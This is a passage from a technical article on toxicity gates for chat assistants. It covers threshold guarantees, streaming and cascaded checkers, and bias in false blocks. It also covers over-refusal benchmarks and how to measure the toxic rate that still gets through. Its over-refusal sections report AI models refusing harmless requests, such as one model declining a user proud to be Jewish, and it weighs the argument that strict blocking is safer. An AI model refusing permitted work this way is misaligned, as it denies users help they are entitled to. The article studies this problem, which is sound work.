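#### What the guarantee assumes

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out three conditions. The labelled responses and the next response must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and it must never increase when the rule is made stricter.

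The guarantee is also an average over both the next response and the labelled sample, so the threshold a developer gets from one sample may let through more than the limit. In the example with 20,000 labels, there is about a 43% chance that the chosen threshold lets through more than 0.02%, and about a 15% chance that it lets through more than 0.03%. Other samples would give stricter thresholds, which brings the average down to the limit.

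A developer who wants 95% confidence in the actual threshold needs a stricter test. With the same 20,000 labels, the threshold would have to block all 20 toxic responses in the sample, instead of being allowed to let three through. This requires a lower threshold, which causes more false blocks.

Retrying can break the condition about stricter rules. If the application refuses after a flag, lowering the threshold can't increase the number of toxic responses delivered. If it generates a new response instead, a lower threshold may reject a harmless draft, and the replacement may be toxic and pass. A developer whose application retries therefore can't rely on the formula and should measure the whole process, including retries, on new messages.

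Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet because users, models and prompts change. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, in tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. These were abrupt changes, and in all of them the model's error rate without filtering was above the target, so the result doesn't predict how quickly a toxicity threshold becomes unreliable. It is still a good reason to choose the threshold again after deploying a new model or prompt. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable.

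Responses from the same conversation also tend to be similar, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. *CORA* keeps whole sequences of actions together when dividing its data, and a developer can do the same with conversations.

#### How much a gate has to block

The guarantee limits the toxic responses that get through but not the false blocks. A gate that stopped everything would meet any limit. Kotte gives the smallest share of outputs that any method must withhold to keep the error rate among the delivered ones at the target:

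minimum share withheld = (rate without a gate − target) / (1 − target)

To lower the toxic rate among delivered responses from 0.1% to 0.01%, the assistant has to withhold at least 0.09% of its responses, or 180 a day. A checker that ranked every toxic response above every harmless one could reach that rate by withholding only those 180. The running example's checker reaches almost the same rate but withholds 1,179 a day. Changing the threshold can't close that gap, because the checker ranks some harmless responses above toxic ones.

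Limiting the average can also hide a few very bad cases. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) instead limits toxicity among the worst responses, for example the average over the most toxic 10%. Its experiment used Llama 2 7B to generate 40 continuations for each of 10,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and used 60% of the openings to choose the threshold. The method sets a threshold on a machine's score to limit toxicity as people would score it. *C-SafeGen* instead limits the guard's own estimate of risk, so a toxic response that the guard confidently classifies as safe counts as almost no risk.

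#### Checkers that only answer yes or no

Some checkers give no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Jawad and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude API doesn't return word probabilities, and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. Developers can still change the errors such an LLM judge makes by rewording its prompt.

In the simpler method, the developer chooses among candidate prompts much as in Prompt Risk Control, with the miss rate as the risk. With 20 candidates, a target miss rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the developer must test each prompt on at least 57 toxic examples, and a prompt tested on exactly 57 must catch them all to qualify.

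A second version feeds the test results back into the search, which rewrites qualified prompts to block harmless text less often and unqualified ones to miss harmful text less often. It limits what the search can learn from the test examples, so that the guarantee still holds when they are reused. The researchers tested both versions on security attacks rather than toxicity. A developer would also need toxic examples that represent the assistant's actual responses. If 0.1% of responses are toxic, finding 57 such examples means reading about 57,000 random responses.

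### Checking a response while it streams

Most chat applications stream responses, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. A gate that checks only complete responses prevents this. If the model takes ten seconds to write an answer and the checker takes 50 milliseconds, the user sees nothing for just over ten seconds instead of starting to read almost immediately. Nearly all of the extra wait comes from holding the text back until the answer is complete, so a faster checker won't help much.

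The alternative is to check the answer while the model is still writing it. In Na's tests of ResponseGuard, the guard reads the answer so far each time the model finishes a sentence, and stops the model once the score reaches the threshold. Na reports that it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through, and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. With the same threshold of 0.5, it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. That rate may be lower in production, because the threshold was chosen for early interception and benchmark answers are harder to judge than ordinary ones. But interrupting even 1% of the assistant's harmless answers would mean about 2,000 interruptions a day.

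Partial checks cause more false alarms, just as splitting a long response into parts does. They also miss context. For example, a check may cover a sentence that quotes a slur but not the next sentence, which explains why people find it offensive.

Training can reduce the errors a classifier makes when it scores an unfinished response. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the complete response will be harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the successor to average its scores over 16 tokens, so that one high score doesn't stop an answer. Their training also gives the most weight to the points where the classifier is most confident of harm, so it heavily penalises confident false alarms.

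A developer also has to decide whether to show each sentence before or after checking it. Stopping dangerous instructions halfway still withholds the remaining steps, but an insult can be complete in one sentence, so a toxicity gate should hold each sentence until it passes. The user then waits for one sentence at a time, which is usually much better than waiting for the whole response. The software also has to stop promptly when the classifier flags the output. In one test of Anthropic's first system, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, enough for a long paragraph.

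When the guard flags a response, the application can replace the visible text with a refusal, or go back to the last sentence that passed and try again from there. *C-SafeGen* does the latter. It treats a likely full stop or line break as the end of a claim, if the claim is long enough, and checks the text there. If the guard flags the text, the model deletes the latest claim and writes another. If the model gets stuck, the system adds random noise to its internal state to make different continuations more likely.

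Going back one claim discards less text than starting over. But Kang and colleagues prove that, without the random disturbance, the final responses have the same distribution as if the model had rewritten the whole response until it passed. The proof assumes that if the guard rejects part of a response, it would also reject any complete response containing that part. Under that assumption, going back one claim takes less computing, but the message that gets toxic drafts half the time still gets a toxic final response 9% of the time.

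### Cascades

Running an accurate checker on every response is expensive, and almost all of the responses are harmless. In a cascade, a cheap checker screens everything and passes only suspicious responses to a costly one:

cost per response = cost of cheap check + share passed on × cost of costly check

In an intermediate system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. Together they cost about 43% as much as running the second classifier on all traffic. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that cost, so they needed a cheaper first stage to save much more.

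A linear probe can screen responses before a larger classifier checks them. It applies a simple formula to the numbers that the generating model computes internally as it writes. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe takes an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In one system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines the verdict. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a model through an API can't build one. The nearest substitute is a small encoder model.

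A cascade also lets the first checker flag many harmless responses without users noticing, because a flag only triggers another check. But any toxic response that the first checker misses reaches the user. For the assistant, suppose the first checker catches 98% of toxic responses and flags 5% of harmless ones. It then sends 196 toxic and 9,990 harmless responses to the second checker. If the second checker flags 180 of the toxic ones and 5% of the harmless ones, the gate stops as many toxic responses as before, with about 500 false blocks instead of 999. The second checker has to keep its false-positive rate at 5% on unusually difficult text, so a developer should measure its errors on responses that the first one flags.

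Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as harmful, and sends only those in between to a language model. They found that this combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The language model handled less than 10% of cases. For a toxicity gate, the upper threshold should be high enough that responses scoring above it have a probability of toxicity greater than the cut-off from the cost rule. Otherwise the gate will block responses that the language model should have checked.

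Minko and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for GLiNER Guard, sending only uncertain cases to a larger model. Their small encoders did much worse on responses than on users' messages in the multilingual test, so a developer may have to send the larger model a greater share of responses to get good results.

### What gates cost in practice

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on the drawbacks of a blocking system for a large chatbot. Sharma and colleagues report that the 2025 version of its system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure is based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

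Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries and roughly 1% extra computing for the 2026 successor. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the new system recorded its verdicts but did not act on them. The computing figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model, so the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

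When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the cascade doesn't explain most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. Their intermediate cascade refused 0.036%, slightly less than the final system. The evidence that the final system saves computation is stronger, since it used only 3.5% as much computation as the rebuilt design.

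A well-funded team achieved these figures against dangerous misuse, so they are a poor guide to how a toxicity gate will perform. Few ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with a chemical weapon, but many contain swearing, quarrels or dark humour. The false positive rate also depends on the policy, even within Anthropic's work. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved 2025 method to a different set of rules, the rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. If a toxicity checker could match the 0.05% rate while still catching 90% of toxic responses, the assistant would have about 100 false blocks a day instead of 999, and 64% of its blocks would be correct.

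Delay is easier to predict than refusals, because it depends less on the policy. These are measured times for a single check:

| Guard | Parameters | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, smallest version | 145 million | 19 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 51 ms |
| ResponseGuard | 2 billion | 68 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 744 ms |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 3 billion | 10.1 s |

Na measured ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL on a different GPU from the one Minko and colleagues used for the other models, so small differences in speed mean little. The large differences show that a model's size doesn't reliably predict its speed. GuardReasoner-VL is slow because it generates about 238 tokens before each verdict, while ResponseGuard generates none.

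Checks also take longer under load. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the check that Uber runs on messages to and from its customer-facing agents, mainly to keep conversations on topic and block malicious requests. Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs couldn't do this consistently because of network and serving delays. Uber chose an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. A 3-billion-parameter model was slightly faster in the selection tests, but it wrongly blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

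In load tests on one processor, half of the checks finished within 19 to 25 milliseconds and 90% within about 61. The slowest 1% took longer than 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second and longer than 104 at 50. These times exclude network delays. Uber keeps the checks fast partly by having the model write a single token, and partly by storing the processed instructions and policy, which make up about 93% of the input and are the same for every check. The assistant averages 2.3 responses a second, so one such processor could handle several times its average load. Pal and colleagues report that the gate wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions. At a rate just under 1%, the assistant would have almost 2,000 false blocks a day.

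A gate also needs a rule for responses it can't check because the checker is down or the text is too long. Uber's guard rejects prompts that exceed its length limit, 2.1% of the total, without running the model. If the assistant's gate blocked 2.1% of responses for length, it would stop 4,200 a day, more than three times as many as the checker flags. About four of them would be toxic if long responses were toxic at the same rate as the rest. By the cost rule, a response with a 0.1% chance of being toxic is worth delivering unless a toxic response is at least 999 times as bad as a false block. A developer who puts that ratio lower should deliver unchecked responses, record them, and have people label a sample to find out whether they are toxic more often than average.

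## Who is harmed when harmless responses are blocked?

The running example's gate blocks 999 harmless responses a day, or 0.5% of all harmless responses. These false blocks tend to cluster in certain subjects and ways of speaking, so a few users may encounter them constantly, even though most users would rarely see one if the blocks were spread evenly.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 2% of the assistant's harmless responses go to users from one community, and the checker makes many more mistakes on those responses than on the rest:

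| | Harmless responses | False positive rate | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| This community | 3,996 | 5.4% | 216 |
| Everyone else | 195,804 | 0.4% | 783 |
| Total | 199,800 | 0.5% | 999 |

The community gets 2% of the harmless responses but 22% of the false blocks. The assistant gives each user ten responses a day on average. If errors are independent, a member of this community has a 43% chance of at least one false block on a given day, compared with 4% for other users.

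If the toxic rate and the sensitivity are the same for this community as they are overall, the gate blocks 60 of its harmless responses for each toxic one it stops, compared with between five and six on average. That is worthwhile only if a delivered toxic response is at least 60 times as bad as a false block. A developer who considers it 50 times as bad would approve the gate based on its average performance, even though the gate does this community more harm than good.

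An ordinary validation set would probably not reveal the problem. Among 2,000 randomly chosen harmless responses, about 40 would come from this community, and the checker would flag about two of them.

### Where the uneven errors come from

Abusive comments often target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in the toxic examples that classifiers learn from. A classifier can then reduce its training error by treating the words themselves as signs of abuse. It can make the same mistake with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. Labellers who don't know a dialect add more errors when they mistake ordinary speech for insults.

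Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that a classifier trained on one widely used dataset wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because most tweets in that dialect were labelled offensive in the dataset. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score of 95%.

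The labels caused part of the problem. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the share who said it could offend somebody fell from 42.5% to 33.1%.

An assistant mostly writes standard English, so dialect bias affects it mainly when a response quotes, edits or imitates the user's writing, or when the checker is also given the user's message as context. Identity terms are harder to avoid, because any useful answer to a question about coming out to one's parents will contain them.

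The bias can also change what a model writes. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made GPT-2 less toxic with four methods that all relied on labelled online comments. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. In the original model, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

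One of the four methods generated ten continuations and kept the one with the lowest toxicity score, much like a gate that retries blocked responses. Human raters judged that all four methods gave worse continuations for openings in African American English, and that the models were especially likely to change the subject. A developer who tunes a prompt against a biased checker risks the same result.

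### Has the gap narrowed?

HateCheck, a public set of short test cases from 2021, provides the clearest comparison over time. In the original tests, four models of the time labelled roughly 60% to 82% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested current open models on the same cases, and the smallest version of the guard model Qwen3Guard flagged 52%. That is a modest improvement, though the model may have seen these cases in training.

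They also tested eleven languages, using harmless texts that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to oppose it, and hateful texts that contain no slurs or swearing. These are some of the results:

| Checker | Language | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier (encoder) | English | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| | Arabic | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 57.7% | 18.6% |
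| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| | Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | English | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| | Arabic | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| | Hindi in Latin script | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The larger Qwen3Guard raised about half as many false alarms in English as the encoder. For both guard models, the differences in false alarms between languages were no larger than chance would produce. Misses varied widely between languages, and the gap between the best- and worst-served languages was wider for the larger Qwen3Guard than for the smallest one. The test cases are deliberately difficult, and the guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, so none of these rates would apply to the assistant's traffic. The researchers work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that sells the kind of detection software their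 paper favours, although the test used only public data and open models.

Results on reclaimed slurs from social media are worse. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the community the slur targets. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. The systems' agreement with the community labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system did worse than chance. The general models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so current LLM judges may do better.

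For mentions of identity, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared how often three guard models flagged sentences from web pages:

| Guard | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

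The rates are high because the sample contained only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the identity terms, because the sentences about each group were different. A plain list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the transgender sentences and 48.5% of the cisgender ones, so some of the gap probably reflects how people write about transgender people on the web. A developer can run a cleaner test by swapping only the identity term in a harmless response and comparing the scores.

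Newer guard models are not reliably better on harmless text that resembles hate. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged less of it than the encoder in all eleven languages, but PolyGuard flagged more in nine of them. Large differences between groups also remain. None of these 2026 tests repeats Sap and colleagues' comparison of dialects, so we can't tell from them whether that gap has narrowed. Other recent systems show signs of dialect bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models, which score responses during a language model's training, were 4% less accurate on African American Language and often scored the same text higher in white mainstream English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best emotion classifiers wrongly detected anger more often in African American Language, and that GPT-4o-mini missed joy in it at least 3.5 times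 as often.

### Harmless tasks that need offensive words

Sometimes a user's task requires a response that contains abusive language. Someone who receives a threatening letter in Polish needs an accurate translation, threats included. Requests like this lowered GPT-5.5's hate score because the grader counted the translations as violations, although OpenAI's policies allow them. A safety report can correct this mistake in a footnote, but if the same grader were used to block responses, users would not get their translations.

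Content moderators have similar needs, because a useful explanation of why a comment broke the rules will usually quote it. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 64% to 66% of the harmless cases that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it. The same weakness could affect a tenant who wants help writing a complaint about a neighbour's racist abuse, or a novelist who needs a cruel line for a villain.

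Some guards may block health and sex education because they flag much the same vocabulary as a blocklist. Stranisci and colleagues found that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately with the list of sexual words, with a kappa of about 0.50. Qwen3Guard also marked a sentence about how doctors examine warts as "controversial", in the category of unethical acts. Two linguistics students read 500 of the study's sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each against the harm of removing it, and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guards flagged. The sample contained extra cases on which the automatic systems gave different results, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often the guards are wrong in general.

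### Over-refusal benchmarks

The assistant's own model can also refuse a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal. An over-refusal looks the same to the user as a false block, and the two rates add together. If the model refuses 0.2% of harmless requests and the gate blocks 0.5% of the harmless answers to the rest, about 0.7% of harmless requests go unanswered.

XSTest, from 2024, was an early test of over-refusal. According to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), it has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts reveal when a model scores well on the safe ones by answering everything. OR-Bench likewise includes 600 toxic prompts as a control.

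*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on both benchmarks. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. On XSTest, Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.44%. Average refusal rates again hid differences between groups. On a third benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused to answer a user who wrote only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

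*ORFuzz* (2025) notes that fixed benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench often fail to trigger over-refusal in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

A low average refusal rate can hide near-total refusal in one subject, so a biology teacher can't use it to predict how often a model will refuse harmless biology questions. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, mostly in a few areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at harmless biology prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These results come from only twelve prompts, tried five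 times each, and the prompts weren't about toxicity.

### The dispute over strict blocking

Defenders of strict blocking argue that a homework tutor could do more damage by encouraging a child to self-harm even once than through thousands of needless refusals. Suppose a lower threshold let the running example's gate catch 190 toxic responses a day instead of 180, while false blocks rose from 999 to 4,000. Each additional toxic response stopped would come with about 300 more false blocks. Few people would accept that tradeoff to stop a sarcastic remark to an adult, but many would accept it to protect a ten-year-old from something severe.

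The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also treats children as a special case, requiring services within its scope to assess risks to them. An assessment has to consider the harmful responses a gate misses, but that is not a reason to ignore the harmless ones it blocks. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require these assessments to include performance by language.

Another defence of a strict gate is that the product might not be released without it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to the less capable Opus when its misuse classifiers flag them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* argues that users who dislike getting Opus about 5% of the time should compare this with getting it all the time, because Anthropic would not have released Fable without the classifiers. The same argument could apply to a children's tutor whose developer would otherwise offer only fixed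 exercises.

Critics reply that strict blocking often harms the people it is supposed to protect. A child who asks whether an adult's behaviour is abuse needs an answer, and that answer contains the words most likely to trigger a block. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of a minority dialect may have to change how they write to get good service. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

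Strictness is also a poor sign of safety when comparing different models. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the refusal rate on harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (−0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% and gave harmful answers to 0.16%. Lowering the threshold of any given checker does catch more harmful responses, but these results mean that a better model or checker may reduce both kinds of error. There are also ways to protect children other than blocking. Anthropic found room for improvement in some areas of child safety in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and largely dealt with it by changing the system prompt.

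The argument for strict blocking is strongest for severe harms and young users, and much weaker otherwise. If the checker scores each type of harm separately, a developer can therefore set a low blocking threshold for threats and encouragement of self-harm, and a higher one for profanity and rudeness.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Setting a separate threshold for one group can reduce its false blocks. In the example above, raising the threshold for the affected community until its false positive rate was 0.4% would prevent about 200 false blocks a day. If sensitivity there fell from 90% to 50%, about two of the community's four daily toxic responses would get through instead of fewer than one. The change would therefore avoid roughly 125 false blocks for each additional toxic response delivered. This is worthwhile if one delivered toxic response is considered as harmful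 as 50 false blocks, but it gives the community less protection from abuse.

To set a separate threshold for each dialect, the application would have to guess each user's background from their writing, and treating people differently on that basis could breach discrimination law. But a single threshold also leads to unequal treatment. *How AI Fails* (2025), which tested an encoder trained on online comments, concludes that at any threshold, one group is silenced more than another for saying the same thing in a different dialect.

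Languages are easier to detect, so an application could set a separate threshold for each one. The encoder that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave harmless texts a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 would block a typical harmless text in Portuguese but not in French. Separate thresholds would correct this shift in scores, but they can't help when a checker fails to rank hateful texts above harmless ones. In Arabic, a hateful text outscored a harmless one only 59% of the time with either of the larger guard models, compared with 50% for guessing.

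Developers can write exceptions for topics into the policy, for example to allow faithful translations. Exceptions that depend on social context work less reliably. When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its violation scores also fell for derogatory uses, so the change resembled a higher threshold more than a better understanding of the posts. Adding definitions made Llama 3 less accurate. The models that could explain their verdicts used wording from the definitions both when they called a use reclaimed and when they called it derogatory, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that an exception works.

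Replacing the checker may achieve more than adjusting it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several models on the same balanced set of about 1,400 texts from seven benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 84.8% of the harmless texts and missed 7.7% of the harmful ones. A version of the same model trained to reason flagged 16.5% and missed 20.8%, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%.

### Softer actions and appeals

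A false block does less damage if the user still gets an answer. An assistant can pass a flagged request to a second model, as Fable 5 does, and then check the new response. An application for adults could put mildly offensive text behind a warning and block only threats and severe abuse.

People can also review the doubtful cases. Hu found that removing the cases a model was least confident about lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, although some benefited much more than others. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak those languages. Reviewing only doubtful cases doesn't catch confident mistakes, however. If a checker gives a harmless phrase in dialect a score of 0.95, no reviewer will see it unless the developer also sends some high-scoring responses for review.

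Users can sometimes contest a refusal within the conversation. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* calls that model's refusals more acceptable because users have traditionally been able to talk Claude out of a mistaken one. A gate doesn't take explanations into account, so the developer has to build a way to appeal, such as a button that sends the stored response to a reviewer. If users appealed a tenth of the assistant's 1,179 daily blocks, one reviewer could read the appeals in about an hour, at half a minute each.

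The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of false blocks because users can't see what the gate withheld, and those who encounter false blocks most often may leave. Appeals are more useful for finding topics that the developer hadn't thought to test.

### Reporting errors by segment

The developer needs enough labelled responses from each group or topic to find uneven error rates. In the example above, about 170 harmless responses from the affected community and as many from other users would usually be enough to detect the difference between 5.4% and 0.4%. Smaller differences require more responses. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that detecting one group with a 15% error rate takes about 800 cases per group when the usual rate is 10%.

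When a developer compares many groups, some will appear to have higher error rates than others by chance. If ten groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the developer tests 100 cases from each, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average. This also happens when errors are rare. If the true false positive rate is 0.5% in all ten groups and the developer tests 400 harmless responses from each, the lowest measured rate will typically be 0% and the highest 1%.

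Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling the verdicts among the groups many times, keeping each group's size the same, to see how large a gap chance alone produces. The developer can then report the chance gap beside the observed one, with each group's error rate, number of cases and interval. Cases from the same conversation or template should stay together in the shuffle, because they tend to share errors.

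The report should give misses as well as false positives for every group. Sabadin and colleagues tested a word list whose Hindi entries were in Devanagari script on texts in Latin script, so it couldn't match a single word. It flagged none of the harmless Hindi texts, the best result for any language, but it also missed all of the hateful ones.

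## How can the rate be measured once blocking is on?

A developer can't measure the rate of toxic responses that still reach users with the same checker that does the blocking. Every delivered response scored below the checker's threshold, so it would measure a toxic rate of zero however many toxic responses got through. In the running example, the gate delivers 198,821 responses a day and 20 of them are toxic, so the actual rate is 0.010%.

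### Three rates to log

The developer needs to keep three rates apart:

| Rate | Count | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic before the gate | 200 | 200,000 drafts | 0.100% |
| Blocked | 1,179 | 200,000 drafts | 0.590% |
| Toxic among delivered | 20 | 198,821 delivered responses | 0.010% |

The blocked rate is an exact count, while both toxic rates need human labels. But the blocked rate can be misleading on its own, because it would rise if the developer lowered the threshold, even if the assistant hadn't changed. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object to social media companies' takedown counts for the same reason in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, since an increase in takedowns can result from more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy.

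A keyword filter built for 1.7 million comments from news sites shows why the delivered rate matters. Of those comments, 5.9% were toxic. The filter was about 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 4.1% of the comments it let through were toxic.

To calculate all three rates, the application has to store blocked drafts as well as delivered responses. It should also mark the fixed messages that replace blocked drafts, so nobody counts them as answers. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. When OpenAI's service returns an error instead of scores, the application should record the response as unchecked rather than harmless.

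The gate can also change the traffic. Suppose half of the users whose answers it blocks ask again, and 10% of the new drafts are toxic. The assistant then writes about 590 more drafts a day, 59 of them toxic, and the toxic rate measured before the gate rises from 0.10% to 0.13% even though the model hasn't changed. Reporting first attempts separately from repeated requests avoids this confusion.

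### Estimating what gets through

The simplest method is for people to label a random sample of delivered responses. Estimating a rate of 0.010% to within half its value takes about 154,000 labels, or almost 1,300 hours of reading at half a minute each. The sample would contain about 15 toxic responses. The estimate for toxic responses delivered would then range from 10 to 30 a day. Since the gate catches 180 a day, its sensitivity would be between 86% and 95%.

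Reviewers can save work by sampling more heavily from the responses that scored just below the threshold, then reweighting the results as with any score-weighted sample. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring delivered responses each day contain 12 of the 20 toxic ones. Over a month, about 8,400 labels from that group and 68,000 from the rest would match the precision of the 154,000 random labels. Most of the labels are still needed for the low-scoring group, which contains the other eight toxic responses each day. A developer who skipped that group would estimate 12 toxic responses a day instead of 20 and could not detect the error from the data collected.

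The scores that guide the sampling can come from a classifier separate from the gate. In a simulation, Wei and colleagues took the comments that had passed their keyword filter and grouped them by such a classifier's score. They labelled a few comments from each group, then labelled more from the groups where toxic and harmless comments were most mixed. This saved up to half the labels that a random sample would need.

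Alternatively, a second checker can run on every delivered response, and people can review the ones it flags. If it had the same error rates as the gate and its errors were independent of the gate's, it would flag about 1,010 delivered responses a day, including 18 of the 20 toxic ones. Reviewing them would take one person a long working day. Without that review, a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise the measured rate from 0.010% to about 0.11%.

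### When two checkers miss the same responses

A second checker finds far fewer of the toxic responses that get past the gate if it tends to miss the same ones. Suppose it also catches 180 of the 200 toxic drafts, made up of 175 that the gate catches and only five of the 20 that the gate misses. The other 15 might be contemptuous but polite, and both checkers might rely on rude words. A developer who assumed that the second checker catches 90% of the toxic responses that the gate misses would divide five by 0.9 and estimate about six a day instead of 20.

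Capture-recapture, a method for estimating totals from two incomplete counts, fails in the same way. The estimate is the product of the two checkers' counts of confirmed toxic drafts, divided by the number that both found. Each checker finds 180. If their errors were independent, they would have 162 drafts in common, and the estimate would be 180 × 180 / 162 = 200, the correct total. With the shared blind spots, they have 175 in common and the estimate is 185. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied this method to a keyword search and a semantic search of the same sample. The searches found 49 and 56 matching markets, with 30 in common, which gives an estimate of 91. The paper warns that such estimates are too low when the two searches tend to find the same items, and treats the result as a diagnostic rather than a true total.

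Toxicity checkers often miss the same kinds of harmful text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services on ToxiGen, a partly synthetic dataset that includes implicit hate speech. All five missed at least a third of the hateful texts. Perspective missed 75%, compared with 21% on a set of more explicit comments. Adding another commercial service to this kind of gate might therefore reveal few of the harmful responses the gate misses.

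LLM judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

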